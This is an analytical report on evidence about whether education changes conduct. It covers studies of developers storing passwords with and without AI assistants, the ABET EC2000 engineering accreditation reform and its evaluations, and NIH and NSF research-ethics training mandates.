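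Better examples on the web could also make code safer. Fischer and colleagues found code from Stack Overflow in 15 per cent of 1.3 million Android apps, and 98 per cent of the code they analysed had at least one insecure part (figures from Naiakshina and colleagues). In Bonn, however, most of the pages that students copied from recommended strong methods, and the students' passwords were safer as a result. Correcting one popular answer may therefore do more for code security than a lecture to one class.

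Safe tools can't completely replace training, because someone has to build the safe default and someone has to choose it over a faster or more familiar alternative. Education may have its largest effect through these people. The password studies also suggest teaching the managers and clients who write instructions. If one sentence in the instructions accounts for most of the improvement in security, they need to know to include it, and many computing graduates become managers.

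### Developers who rely on AI

AI assistants can write password-hashing code in seconds, so they could make up for a programmer's missing knowledge. Yardim and colleagues tested whether they also make up for a programmer not thinking to hash passwords. Between February and June 2024, 80 freelancers took part in the study. Nearly all had a university degree, and they averaged almost seven years' experience with Java. The researchers randomly assigned 20 of them to each of four sets of instructions. After submission, they asked anyone whose code stored readable passwords to store them securely.

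| Instruction | Stored readable passwords at first | Average score at first (out of 7) | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Use an AI tool and store passwords securely | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Telling participants to store passwords securely made a large difference, as it had before AI assistants existed, but the study detected no effect from telling them to use AI. Of the 40 participants who were told about security, 31 said they would have stored the passwords safely anyway, but only four of the 20 who received no instructions did. After the follow-up request, the group without instructions had the highest average score, so a colleague who reviews the code and asks one question may do as much good as a warning at the start.

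Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI helps when people are also given a security instruction. Of the 20 freelancers who received both instructions, 13 used an AI tool, and all 13 hashed the passwords. Six of the other seven stored readable passwords. However, the researchers did not choose who followed the instruction to use AI. Someone who skims the instructions is likely to miss both parts, so the difference may reflect careful reading more than help from AI. The randomised comparison, in the last two rows of the table, shows no sign of a benefit. Nor did AI help the seven freelancers in the group without instructions who used it anyway. Only one of them protected the passwords at first.

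A smaller study in the same paper, in which researchers watched 21 students do the task in late 2023, shows how this happens. One student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and the reply recommended hashing them with a standard tool. The student adopted every suggestion except that one, and later told the interviewer that security had not come to mind.

Yardim and colleagues review earlier experiments on AI and security, which had mixed results. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The participants who distrusted the assistant and worded their requests carefully wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. Asare and colleagues found, in a study of 25 students, that an assistant might improve security on a complex task.

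All these results come from people who asked an assistant for pieces of code and pasted them in. By late 2026 many developers hand a whole feature to an AI agent, which then makes choices about storage that the developer may never see. If the agent builds only what the request mentions, it will repeat the Bonn students' mistake faster than they made it. If it protects passwords without being asked, its users no longer need to think of it. An AI company could set that default for millions of people at once, more than any degree requirement reaches.

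Security knowledge would still help a developer judge what the AI produces. Four of the 13 freelancers who followed both instructions used a fast hash function with no salt, which a thief with the database could attack fairly easily. One student in the smaller study also ended up with an unsalted hash. ChatGPT first recommended a strong method, but the student couldn't install the tool it needed and asked for a way to hash a password without such a tool. The new answer left out the salt, and the student pasted it in.

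## The engineering accreditation reform of 2000 and its measured effects

ABET rewrote its criteria for engineering degrees in the 1990s, made the new version compulsory in 2001, and then paid a university research team to find out whether graduates had changed. Nobody has compared computing graduates from before and after a new accreditation rule on ethics or security.

### From required courses to required outcomes

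For most of the second half of the twentieth century, ABET's engineering criteria specified in detail the curriculum, staffing and facilities of an accredited degree. By the 1980s employers were complaining that new engineers had good technical knowledge but communicated badly, worked poorly in teams and did not appreciate the social side of engineering. Many deans replied that ABET's rules on courses and credit hours left them no room to fix this. Lattuca, Terenzini and colleagues (2006) describe in *The Changing Face of Engineering Education* how a representative of two groups of deans took their complaint to ABET in 1992, when some deans were already suggesting a rival accreditor. ABET held three workshops, circulated draft criteria, and in 1996 adopted them as Engineering Criteria 2000, or EC2000.

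EC2000 dropped most of the rules about courses and listed 11 outcomes, lettered (a) to (k), that every engineering graduate had to attain. Most were technical or practical, such as designing experiments and working in teams. Outcome (f) was "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility". Outcome (h) was an education broad enough to understand the effects of engineering on society, and (j) was knowledge of contemporary issues. Departments had to assess their students on all 11 and use the results to improve their teaching.

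ABET began requiring engineering programmes to address ethical issues in the early 1980s, but many never did so in a substantive way, according to an essay from the Online Ethics Center (2006). Electronic Design's *Should Engineering Students Take Ethics* cites surveys in which nearly 70 per cent of institutions with accredited degrees did not require all students to take an ethics-related course. EC2000 made ethics an outcome, which tested whether departments would take a neglected topic more seriously. ABET made the same change to its ethics rule for computing in 2009.

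Four universities tried the new criteria in 1996 and 1997. Departments due for review between 1998 and 2000 could choose the old criteria or the new, and those that chose the old ones put off their first EC2000 review for six years. From 2001 ABET applied EC2000 to every engineering programme that came up for review.

Departments welcomed the freedom of the new criteria more than the paperwork. *Program Objectives Outcomes and Assessments*, a critique of the criteria, reports that many programmes had major difficulties with the assessment rules, including some on their second review under EC2000. Riley (2012) objected that requiring evidence of specified outcomes constrained what teachers could do in the classroom.

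### What graduates and employers reported

ABET commissioned the study from Pennsylvania State University in 2002. *Engineering Change* (Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein, 2006) covered 203 programmes in seven branches of engineering at 40 institutions. In 2003–04 the researchers surveyed the people who taught and ran the programmes, 4,330 students about to graduate in 2004, and about 5,400 1994 graduates. Both classes rated their own abilities at the time of graduation, from 1 ("no ability") to 5 ("high ability"). The researchers adjusted the averages for the kind of university and for differences between the classes, such as admission test scores and family income.

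The class of 2004 rated itself higher on all nine scales that the researchers built from the 11 outcomes. The table shows the five scales for which they highlighted the size of the difference.

| Ability | Class of 1994 | Class of 2004 | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Applying engineering skills | 3.56 | 3.95 | 0.47 |
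| Working in groups | 3.83 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Ethics and professionalism | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.46 |
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 | 0.07 |

A difference of 0.46 standard deviations would put the average 2004 graduate above roughly two-thirds of the class of 1994. Graduates' ratings of their mathematics and science skills did not fall, although some staff had feared that the new outcomes would crowd out those subjects. Computer scientists had the same worry about ethics.

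Teaching had changed as well, though emphasis on ethics had grown less than the graduates' ratings might suggest. Programme chairs and teachers rated the change in emphasis on professionalism and societal issues on a five-point scale from a significant decrease to a significant increase. The chairs' ratings were almost one point above the middle of the scale, and the teachers' ratings, for a course they taught regularly, were about half a point above it.

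Employers were less positive. Of the 1,622 the team surveyed, more than 90 per cent thought new engineers were adequately prepared in mathematics, science and technical skills. Employers also saw modest improvements in teamwork and communication over the previous seven to ten years. But barely half were satisfied with graduates' understanding of the organisational, cultural and environmental setting of their work, and on the whole they thought this understanding had declined. *A Longitudinal Study of the ABET Outcomes-Based Accreditation Model* (2011), a conference presentation of the results, reports that about one in four employers saw a decline.

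So graduates reported their largest gain in an area where employers saw a slight loss. The two groups answered different questions, and a graduate can follow world affairs without understanding a client's budget. Employers also relied on their memories of earlier recruits. But they had watched the graduates work, so their answers are a reason to doubt that the 0.80 measures what graduates could do.

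Nearly three-quarters of the employers surveyed called it highly important or essential that new engineers understand their ethical responsibilities, but the survey did not cover how well new engineers understood them. About a quarter rated understanding engineering in its global and social context that highly, which may be why departments felt little pressure from recruiters to teach it.

### Whether EC2000 caused the change

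Seventy per cent of programme chairs said ABET had a moderate or strong influence on changes to their curriculum. Only 28 per cent of teachers said the same about changes to their own courses. Teachers mostly credited themselves (82 per cent) or feedback from students (54 per cent).

Chairs may see ABET's influence everywhere because they deal with accreditors and have to explain the curriculum to them. A teacher who adds a group project after a department meeting may not know that the meeting was about accreditation. When the researchers controlled for other influences, ABET still had an effect on every kind of course change that teachers reported, and on two of the three kinds of programme change that chairs reported. Deans' answers fell between those of chairs and teachers. They called ABET one of several important influences, and rarely said that EC2000 had changed their priorities.

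The timing of reviews allowed a better test. *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes* (Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues, 2007) divided the programmes into 87 that had an early EC2000 review, 68 that had one on schedule after 2001, and 48 that had postponed it. ABET had not yet reviewed those 48 under the new criteria when the class of 2004 filled in its questionnaires, so the researchers expected graduates of those programmes to lag behind.

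Volkwein and colleagues found almost no lag. They made 51 comparisons between pairs of groups across 17 measures of students' experiences and abilities, and only six showed a significant difference, three of which favoured the programmes that had deferred. In the class of 1994, by contrast, the deferring programmes had the lowest average on 14 of the 17 measures, and they made the largest gains on 13 between the two classes. The researchers concluded that every department had known since 1996 that an EC2000 review was coming, and that the weaker ones had deferred to give themselves time to catch up.

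This is a reasonable reading, and the catching up is the study's best evidence that EC2000 had an effect. If it is right, ABET's announcement caused most of the improvement before any reviewer arrived. But reviewed and unreviewed programmes would also have had similar results if something else had improved all of them. Employers had been demanding these skills since the 1980s, and the National Science Foundation spent the 1990s funding groups of universities to reform engineering teaching. Weak programmes also had more room to improve, so they might have caught up without a new rule.

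The deferring programmes had not been behind on ethics, so the catch-up argument doesn't apply there. In 1994 their graduates rated their grasp of ethics and professionalism about as highly as graduates of other programmes did. By 2004 they rated it slightly higher, by 0.08 of a point, than graduates of the programmes reviewed on schedule. Ratings for ethics therefore rose at least as much where ABET had not yet checked as where it had. Either departments responded to the published rule before a review, or the rule had little to do with the rise.

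If computing departments also respond to new rules before their reviews, comparing programmes that met the 2019 security rule early with those that met it late would show little difference even if the rule worked. Comparing graduates from before and after the rule's publication would be more reliable, provided researchers tested both groups in the same way.

### Ten-year-old memories

The Penn State team asked the class of 2004 to rate its current abilities, and asked the class of 1994, after ten years at work, to rate the abilities it once had. In *Apples and Oranges* (2008), Terenzini, Lattuca and colleagues list conditions that make students' reports about themselves trustworthy. The questions should concern recent activities and should not tempt people to give the answer that sounds best. The questions put to the class of 1994 did not meet the first condition, and it is doubtful that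 any question about ethics meets the second.

Time at work could bias the older group's self-ratings. An engineer who has spent ten years dealing with regulators, clients and angry neighbours knows how little a new graduate understands about society, and may give their younger self a lower rating as a result. The same engineer has less reason to revise their opinion of their calculus. This bias would produce a large apparent gain in societal understanding and almost none in mathematics, which is what the study found. EC2000 would produce the same pattern if it worked, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

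The gain in ethics was only 0.38 of a point, so most of it would disappear if the class of 1994 had underrated itself by a third of a point. Comparing early and deferring programmes doesn't rule out this bias either, because the 1994 graduates of both groups had the same ten years to forget. The team could have checked for it by asking the class of 2004 the same questions in 2014.

The researchers defended self-reports by citing studies in which people's ratings of their own learning correlated at 0.50 to 0.70 with their scores on tests such as the Graduate Record Examination. Those correlations show that students who rate themselves highly tend to do better than others in the same group, but not that two classes a decade apart mean the same thing by "high ability".

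Exam scores would have settled some of this, and the original plan included them. They were to come from the Fundamentals of Engineering examination, a national multiple-choice test that is the first step towards an engineering licence, but the team could not get permission to use them. Terenzini and colleagues later proposed matching survey answers to exam results at five universities. Only 14 programmes there had at least five graduates who had both answered the survey and taken the exam. That was too few programmes for a useful analysis, so the researchers set out to recruit more universities.

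The exam does include ethics, and Barry's *Methods of incorporating understanding of professional and ethical responsibility* used results from nine public universities between 1996 and 2005 to compare ways of teaching it. Scores had some statistical relationship to the amount of ethics a programme required, but the pattern was inconsistent, so more teaching did not reliably go with higher scores. Departments kept adding ethics partly because ABET's reviewers never told them clearly how much was enough. Computer science departments had the same trouble with CSAB's evaluators.

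Most of the people the team contacted did not reply. *Engineering Change* gives response rates of 42 per cent for the class of 1994 and 34 per cent for the class of 2004, while Volkwein and colleagues give 34 and 36 per cent. The researchers weighted the answers to give each class the right mix of sexes and engineering fields. They could not correct for the possibility that alumni who answer a long questionnaire from their old college are unusually attached to it.

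The reform also left no unaffected group of engineering graduates for comparison, since 96 per cent of American engineering programmes had ABET accreditation. Volkwein and colleagues doubted that the engineering result would carry over to fields where universities can easily do without accreditation, and computing is one of those fields.

ABET paid for much of the study and published it. George Peterson of ABET also co-wrote the article about it with Lattuca and colleagues. The researchers reported the employers' criticisms and the teachers' low opinion of ABET's influence, so there is little sign that ABET suppressed anything. But their conclusion that EC2000 had a "positive, and sometimes substantial, impact" on learning is stronger than a comparison of recent impressions with old memories can support.

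### Students who cared less by the end

The sociologist Erin Cech questioned the same 326 engineering students repeatedly, from their first year until 18 months after graduation, so she did not have to rely on their memories (*Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, 2014). The students attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College and Olin College of Engineering. They started in 2003, so they took their whole degrees after EC2000 became compulsory.

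Cech asked students how much a successful career depends on taking one's professional and ethical responsibilities seriously, knowing the consequences of technology, and knowing how people use machines. The students also rated how much they personally cared about improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding, and helping people in need.

Concern fell on all of these. *Trained to Disengage* (2010), an earlier version of Cech's study, gives the averages for 245 of the students. Between the first and third years, the importance they placed on understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55 on a five-point scale, and the importance of understanding technology's consequences fell from 4.39 to 3.94. Of the three career questions, the one on professional and ethical responsibilities was closest to ABET's ethics outcome, and its average fell least,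 from 4.31 to 4.19. The combined score for what students personally cared about fell from 2.90 to 2.72 by the fourth year.

In Cech's explanation, students absorb a "culture of disengagement" that treats public welfare as a side issue to real engineering. They learn to leave political and social questions out of technical problems, to respect technical skills more than social ones, and to believe that people succeed or fail on their own merits. In their first year, students rated their programme's emphasis on the foundations of mathematics and science at 3.73 out of 4, but its emphasis on ethical and social issues at 2.81. Cech warned that staff may believe they are teaching responsibility to the public when students are not learning it. The gap between chairs and teachers in the Penn State study suggests how this could happen.

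Students who saw more emphasis on ethics, policy and the humanities in their first year cared more about public welfare later, and their concern fell less. Cech describes this relationship as causal, but the study did not randomly assign students to programmes, and students who already care about ethics may be more likely to notice when a teacher mentions it. A programme's perceived emphasis also did not significantly predict how much students' view of professional and ethical responsibilities changed, which is the outcome that matters most for EC2000.

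The study also had no comparison group of students in other subjects. If history students changed in the same way between 18 and 22, engineering education would not be the cause. "What makes a successful career" is partly a question of fact, and a student who has done two summer internships may have learned, correctly, that employers rarely promote people for thinking about the consequences of technology. Such lessons can't be the whole explanation, because students' personal concern for other people fell too. According to UNC Charlotte's summary of the 2014 article, that concern didn't recover after college among those who took engineering jobs. The four colleges differed little in their students' beliefs, although Olin and Smith had set out to teach engineering differently.

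### How both results can be true

The Penn State team asked graduates what they were able to do, while Cech asked students what they thought was important. A student can learn the engineers' code of ethics thoroughly and still come to believe that it has little to do with getting ahead. The department gets credit for that student if the outcome is worded as "an understanding" of responsibility.

The two studies also made different comparisons. The Penn State study compared one graduating class with another, while Cech compared students with their younger selves. If engineering students have always lost some of their concern during the degree, and EC2000 made the loss smaller, graduates of 2004 would have left college more concerned than graduates of 1994, and Cech would still have seen a decline. But EC2000 could equally have had no effect on the loss, or made it worse by turning ethics into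 something to document. There is no way to tell, because nobody followed a class through college before the reform.

Neither study observed anyone at work. Cech's last survey reached graduates in their first jobs but asked about their beliefs. The Penn State survey could have asked employers about conduct, such as whether new engineers raised safety concerns, but it didn't. There is fairly good evidence that departments changed their teaching under EC2000, and weaker evidence that students learned more. The best evidence suggests that students came to care less, and there is no evidence on whether graduates acted differently at work or whether harm was avoided.

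### Later studies

*Defining a Successful Engineering Career* (Frye and Streiner, 2026) analysed answers to Cech's career questions, collected between 2021 and 2024 from 1,675 first-year engineering students at seven universities in the United States, the Netherlands and China. Students who had covered ethics in a course on another subject rated all three items higher. For professional and ethical responsibilities, their odds of giving a higher rating were 1.76 times those of other students. Taking a general ethics or philosophy course made no detectable difference to any of the three ratings.

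This finding gives only weak support to the case for teaching ethics inside technical courses, as Harvard and Toronto do in computer science. Frye and Streiner questioned each student once, so they can't tell whether the modules changed students' views. They also discarded more than half of the 3,678 questionnaires they collected, for reasons including missing consent and incomplete answers. American students, who made up two-thirds of the sample, gave the highest ratings of the three countries. If they were also more likely to have had such modules, nationality could account for part of the difference.

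A survey of first-year students can't show whether concern falls during the degree. *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System* (2025) sets out a plan to test this at several campuses of California State University, which mainly serve working-class students and students of colour. By contrast, more than half of Cech's sample of 326 were at MIT. The paper describes work in progress, and nobody seems to have published a full replication of Cech's study by late 2026.

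Two other studies, whose abstracts appear in the National Science Foundation's public repository, asked people about their training. In one, researchers interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university about the dangers of AI. Most were deeply concerned, and the majority felt unprepared to handle such problems at work. They said their courses often left out the ethics of technologies like AI or treated it as a "soft skill". Some of them may have taken their first degrees in programmes that ABET doesn't accredit, so the interviews are weak evidence of EC2000's effects.

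The other study surveyed 120 working engineers. It asked whether their undergraduate degrees had trained them in their responsibility for public welfare, then gave each one of four ethical dilemmas at random. Engineers who remembered such training felt better prepared. They were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work, to feel uncomfortable about reporting the problem, or to expect that colleagues might respect them less for reporting it. Fear of losing colleagues' respect is a plausible reason for staying silent in a real case, so a course that reduced it would be worth having. But the study randomised only the dilemmas, not the training, and engineers who care about public welfare may remember their ethics classes better. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the answers may not match what the engineers would do in a real case.

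## Compulsory research-ethics training for scientists

Two American agencies make training in research ethics a condition of their grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds most other sciences, including computer science. Accreditors are not involved. The training, which the agencies call responsible conduct of research, covers research misconduct, defined in federal rules as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and everyday questions such as who deserves credit as an author. Some studies of this training asked scientists what they had done at work, which neither of the large engineering studies did.

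### How the two rules grew

Hicks recounts in *Ethics Training in Science* that, after several misconduct scandals in the late 1980s, the Institute of Medicine called the lack of formal teaching on research ethics a serious flaw in young scientists' training. NIH announced its first requirement for such training on 22 December 1989 and applied it from July 1990, whereas ABET takes about two years to change an accreditation criterion even when nothing goes wrong.

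The first rule covered only institutional training grants, which pay a university to support a group of young researchers, and the application only had to describe a programme of instruction. NIH's *Reminder and Update* (1994) required every trainee on such a grant to receive the instruction, and NIH would return without review any application that lacked a plan. The notice came out in June 1994 but gives January 1993 as the starting date, presumably a misprint. NIH later added similar conditions to individual fellowships, career awards and education grants, and brought them all under one policy in its *Update on the Requirement for Instruction in the Responsible Conduct of Research* (2009).

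That policy covers training, fellowship, career, education and dissertation awards, but not the ordinary research grants that pay many graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

NSF's rule covers the undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on each project because Congress wrote the requirement around research projects. The America COMPETES Act of August 2007 told NSF to require a training plan for them and said the university should describe it in its proposal. Under NSF's *Responsible Conduct of Research* (2009), a university official instead certifies that a plan exists, and NSF sees the plan only if it asks. The university must also verify that the students and postdoctoral researchers have taken the training.

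| In force from | Agency | Who must have training | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | NIH | Trainees on institutional training grants | Applications must describe the instruction |
| January 2010 | NIH | Everyone on training, fellowship, career, education and dissertation awards | Detailed guidance on format, hours and frequency |
| January 2010 | NSF | Students and postdoctoral researchers whom a grant pays to do research | Universities certify that they have a plan |
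| September 2022 | NIH | No change | Video calls count, but not as the only format |
| July 2023 | NSF | Also faculty and other senior researchers | Wider coverage |
| December 2025 | NSF | No change | Training must also cover mentoring, research security, export controls and disclosure |

The last two rows come from the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which rewrote NSF's duty in the U.S. Code (2022). NSF extended the training to senior researchers within a year but took more than three years to enforce the new subjects, which it did through its *Important Notice No. 149* (2025). The notice also created a separate requirement for research-security training, which covers foreign interference and the disclosure of outside funding. Senior researchers must complete it within the 12 months before they submit a proposal. NIH adopted a similar rule for applications due from 25 May 2026, according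 to MIT's *NIH Research Security Training and Disclosures*.

NSF has also proposed to replace its whole grant guide. Cobb (2026) reports in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* that the draft adds security, export controls and disclosure to the guide's section on ethics training. Public comment closed on 24 August 2026, and the guide was still a draft that September, when Neely (2026) described the responses in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*.

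### Hours, formats and enforcement

NIH sets no fixed curriculum but is fairly specific about the form of the training. Acceptable programmes generally give trainees at least eight hours of contact with faculty. Trainees must have instruction at each career stage and at least once every four years, so a student with NIH support through a six-year doctorate would need it twice. NIH suggests eleven topics, among them conflicts of interest, animal and human subjects, peer review, data, authorship, the handling of misconduct and, since 2022, safe research environments. It wants trainees to discuss cases in small groups, with their own faculty taking part.

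A training plan that relies only on online courses does not meet NIH requirements, except for short programmes and unusual cases. NIH's *FY 2022 Updated Guidance* (2022) accepted video as a way to hold real discussions, but not as the only format. Clemson had run its workshops only on Zoom since 2020. In response to the guidance, Clemson University's *NIH issues new guidance for RCR topics* (2022) announced at least one additional hybrid workshop for that autumn.

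NSF does not specify how long the training should be or what format it should take. It received 188 comments on its proposed rule, of which 35 dealt with whether it should give guidance on content, and 11 said that online modules should come with discussion between students and a mentor. NSF left these decisions to the universities. Nineteen respondents mentioned the cost, and some suggested lifting the federal cap on what universities may charge grants for administration. NSF replied that it had no power to do so.

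The training ranges from a semester-long course to a set of web pages with a quiz. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) lists separate courses, workshop series, ethics material inside technical courses, online modules, laboratory discussions and mixtures of these. The most widely used online programme in the United States is the Collaborative Institutional Training Initiative (CITI), which thousands of institutions have used since 2000. A university can use it to meet NSF's rule without any in-person teaching.

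NIH and NSF also check compliance differently. NIH's reviewers rate each training plan as acceptable or unacceptable after they have scored the science, so a poor plan cannot lower the score. If a plan is unacceptable, NIH withholds the money until the applicant submits an acceptable one. Later progress reports must describe the instruction, but NIH does not collect certificates of attendance. NSF leaves most enforcement to universities. Virginia Tech's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Responsible Conduct of Research* gives researchers 30 days from the start of a project to finish the training, after which the university may freeze the project's account.

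Grant conditions changed what universities offered. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002) credits the NIH rule with prompting many institutions to set up their programmes. The conditions also affect universities that accreditors don't influence. Stanford can do without ABET accreditation, but its scientists apply for federal grants, and an undergraduate paid with NSF money to work in a Stanford laboratory must have the training. Neither agency's rule covers students who never join a funded project, or graduates once they move into industry.

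### Whether trained scientists behave better

Melissa Anderson of the University of Minnesota and colleagues looked for a link between training and conduct in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have …* (2007). They used a 2002 survey of scientists with NIH support, which 1,479 of 4,160 early-career and 1,768 of 3,600 mid-career scientists answered (adjusted response rates of 43 and 52 per cent). They sorted problematic behaviour into eight categories, including the handling of data, breaches of policy, misuse of funds and cutting corners. They then estimated how the odds of each varied with a scientist's training and mentoring, adjusting for sex, field, type of doctorate and whether the degree came from abroad.

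Early-career scientists with ethics training were more likely to report problematic handling of data. Mid-career scientists who were taught ethics both in a separate course and within other courses were less likely to report breaches of policy, misuse of funds and cutting corners. Neither group showed an effect across all eight categories. Anderson told a conference that instruction made scientists familiar with policies but had "little effect on attitudes or subsequent misconduct", according to LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007).

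The survey's evidence is far too weak to support that headline. With eight categories and two groups, there are 16 comparisons for each type of training, so the bad result for young scientists may be due to chance. It may also be that scientists who have learned that it is wrong to discard an awkward measurement are more likely to remember doing it. The better results for mid-career scientists may not be due to the training either, because a department that teaches ethics in two ways probably takes it seriously in other ways too.

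Mentoring was more clearly linked to conduct. Early-career scientists whose mentors had discussed ethics or research with them, or had supported them personally, had lower odds of misbehaving. Those whose mentors had advised them on money and professional survival had higher odds. Mentors who explain how to stay funded may also pass on bad habits that help keep a laboratory funded, although the link may instead arise because anxious and ambitious trainees ask for that advice more often. Among mid-career scientists, mentoring on ethics was associated with fewer breaches of policy but no other detectable difference in conduct.

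The survey was done once, before the 2010 rules, when NIH required training for fewer people. It therefore compares scientists who happened to have training with those who did not. It is still the best evidence available on training and behaviour, and it shows no sign of a large benefit.

### What courses improve

Far more studies have tested people before and after a course, or compared them with people who did not take it. To combine studies that used different tests, researchers convert each result into an effect size, usually the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. An effect size of 0.31 means the average person with training scores higher than about 62 per cent of those without it.

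*A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations of ethics programmes and concluded that the overall benefit was modest. The benefit varied with course content, teaching method and evaluation method. A later meta-analysis of 66 studies, covering 106 courses, 10,069 participants and 150 effect sizes, reported sizable benefits and concluded that teaching had improved considerably within about a decade.

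Courses may well have improved, since teachers had years of practice and a growing literature to draw on. But if the result depends partly on the evaluation, as Antes and colleagues found, a shift towards tests that match the course more closely would produce the same trend even if teaching hadn't improved. Most evaluations measure knowledge or decisions in written cases, so even the optimistic meta-analysis is mainly evidence about those. Its findings agree with Toronto's surveys of embedded ethics in computing.

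The pooled studies disagree about which formats work best. Antes and colleagues found that separate courses and seminars improved ethical decisions more than ethics taught inside technical courses, while other researchers have had success with embedded teaching. According to the National Academies, interactive and cooperative formats generally do better, and web-only training has drawn the most criticism, especially when it is pass/fail and students have little contact with anyone. Yet discussion alone isn't enough. One comparison put general discussion at 0.31 and training in following norms at 0.37, both considerably below the best approaches, although both are common.

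*Effective strategies for research integrity training* helps to explain the disagreement. It analyses 75 effect sizes from 30 studies published between 1990 and early 2020, separating them by kind of learning. Knowledge improved when students worked individually and when they discussed ethical standards and applied them. For the other outcomes, successful courses tended not to cover the standards. Overall, courses worked best when students had to deal with a problem that engaged their emotions, and these did better than courses built on intellectual deliberation. Gotterbarn's exercise, in which computing students received secret requests to cheat their customers, was of this kind. An online module that explains the rules and tests recall is suited mainly to improving knowledge.

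Some training seems to do harm. The National Academies cite a study in which students left the training believing that ethical decisions could ruin a career and that other researchers were unethical. A student who believes both has a reason to go along with misconduct. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* reports that the intervention did not have the intended effect and seemed to lead some researchers to rationalise the practices it was meant to discourage.

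### Misconduct before and after the rules

Hicks argues that the training does not work, on the grounds that misconduct has risen since it became compulsory. More than 20 years after the NIH rule, the federal Office of Research Integrity was handling a record number of cases, and retractions of scientific papers had grown exponentially since 2005. A study of 2,047 retracted papers attributed 67 per cent of them to misconduct.

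These counts cannot settle the question because they include only misconduct that somebody noticed, and more people are now looking for it. According to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*, allegations have multiplied with sites such as PubPeer, where readers point out suspicious images and data, and most of the accused are not found responsible. Journals have also become more willing to retract papers, and scientists publish more each year. Many retracted papers come from countries where American funders do not set the rules.

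Even within the United States, the rule covered only part of the workforce before 2010. *A Framework for Improving the Quality of Research in the Biological Sciences* notes that training in research integrity has focused on young scientists, although people at every rank commit misconduct. A professor who faked data in 2008 may never have taken a compulsory course. The misconduct totals would look much the same whether training slowed the rise in misconduct or had no effect.

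Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask scientists directly. *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research* summarises an American survey in which 0.3 per cent of investigators admitted falsification, 1.4 per cent plagiarism, 10 per cent assigning authorship inappropriately and 15.3 per cent dropping data points on a gut feeling. *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* cites a meta-analysis of 42 surveys in 18 countries that arrived at 2.9 per cent for misconduct of some kind. Such figures depend heavily on the wording, so two surveys from different decades would show a trend only if they asked the same questions.

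Outright fraud is also too rare for most studies to detect a change. Suppose a course halved the share of scientists who falsify results, from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting this, a study would need about 15,600 people who took the course and as many who didn't, in total nearly ten times the number who replied to Anderson's survey. About 270 people in each group would be enough to show that a course had halved the number who drop data on a gut feeling. That is an ordinary size for a study, yet in 2017 the National Academies cited only two attempts to assess how training affects behaviour.

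The NSF rule offered a reasonable opportunity to study the effects of training. It covered students on NSF grants from January 2010 but not students on some other grants, so a researcher could have asked both groups the same questions in 2009 and again a few years later. The comparison would have had a flaw, because students on other grants might also have been trained. NSF let universities extend the training to everyone, which is easier than tracking who is on which grant. One respondent had urged NSF to make research on the effects of training a priority, and NSF answered that it was not an explicit priority, though it might fund such proposals. ABET, by contrast, commissioned its study of EC2000 the year after those criteria became compulsory.

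### Shared norms or box-ticking

Most defenders of compulsory training don't claim that it reduces fraud. Michael Kalichman, whose work the National Academies draw on, thinks its effect on misconduct can't be known and would judge courses by whether they improve ethical decisions. The National Academies argue that young scientists pick up the norms of research in any case, usually haphazardly and from whoever they work beside. A course at least teaches the norms deliberately and to everyone. Anderson found that instruction makes scientists familiar with policies, which supports this argument.

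A shared vocabulary could also help people who object. A student who knows what counts as falsification, and which office handles complaints, can challenge a supervisor on grounds that the university has to take seriously. But there is little evidence that training protects those who report misconduct. Engineers who remembered training in public welfare worried less about how colleagues would react to a report, but only in hypothetical cases. In *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students’ priorities*, former students of a semester-long course felt better prepared to face scientific wrongdoing. In earlier research, students felt less prepared after a week-long module, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know. Neither result shows that students reported more misconduct or suffered less when they did.

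Critics say the mandates mostly produce paperwork. *A Framework for Improving the Quality of Research in the Biological Sciences* says students often see the training as a rite of passage on the way to a degree. One researcher interviewed for *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)* complained that funders add "tick boxes" without adding training or capacity. The National Academies describe how teachers signal that the subject doesn't matter, for example by leaving it to the last lecture or to a guest when the professor is away. In 1991, CSAB's evaluators worried about the same habit in computing departments.

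This criticism is more plausible for NSF than for NIH. NIH requires universities to show eight hours of discussion with faculty, which they have to organise, while NSF only requires them to certify a plan, so they can buy a module. NSF has since added subjects to the same certification without adding any hours, so export controls and disclosure rules now compete with ethics for students' time. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds* describes the 2026 draft as adding "national security literacy" to a requirement that used to be about ethics. No study seems to have compared the conduct of researchers under the two agencies' rules, so the judgement that NIH's rules are better designed rests on evidence about training formats.

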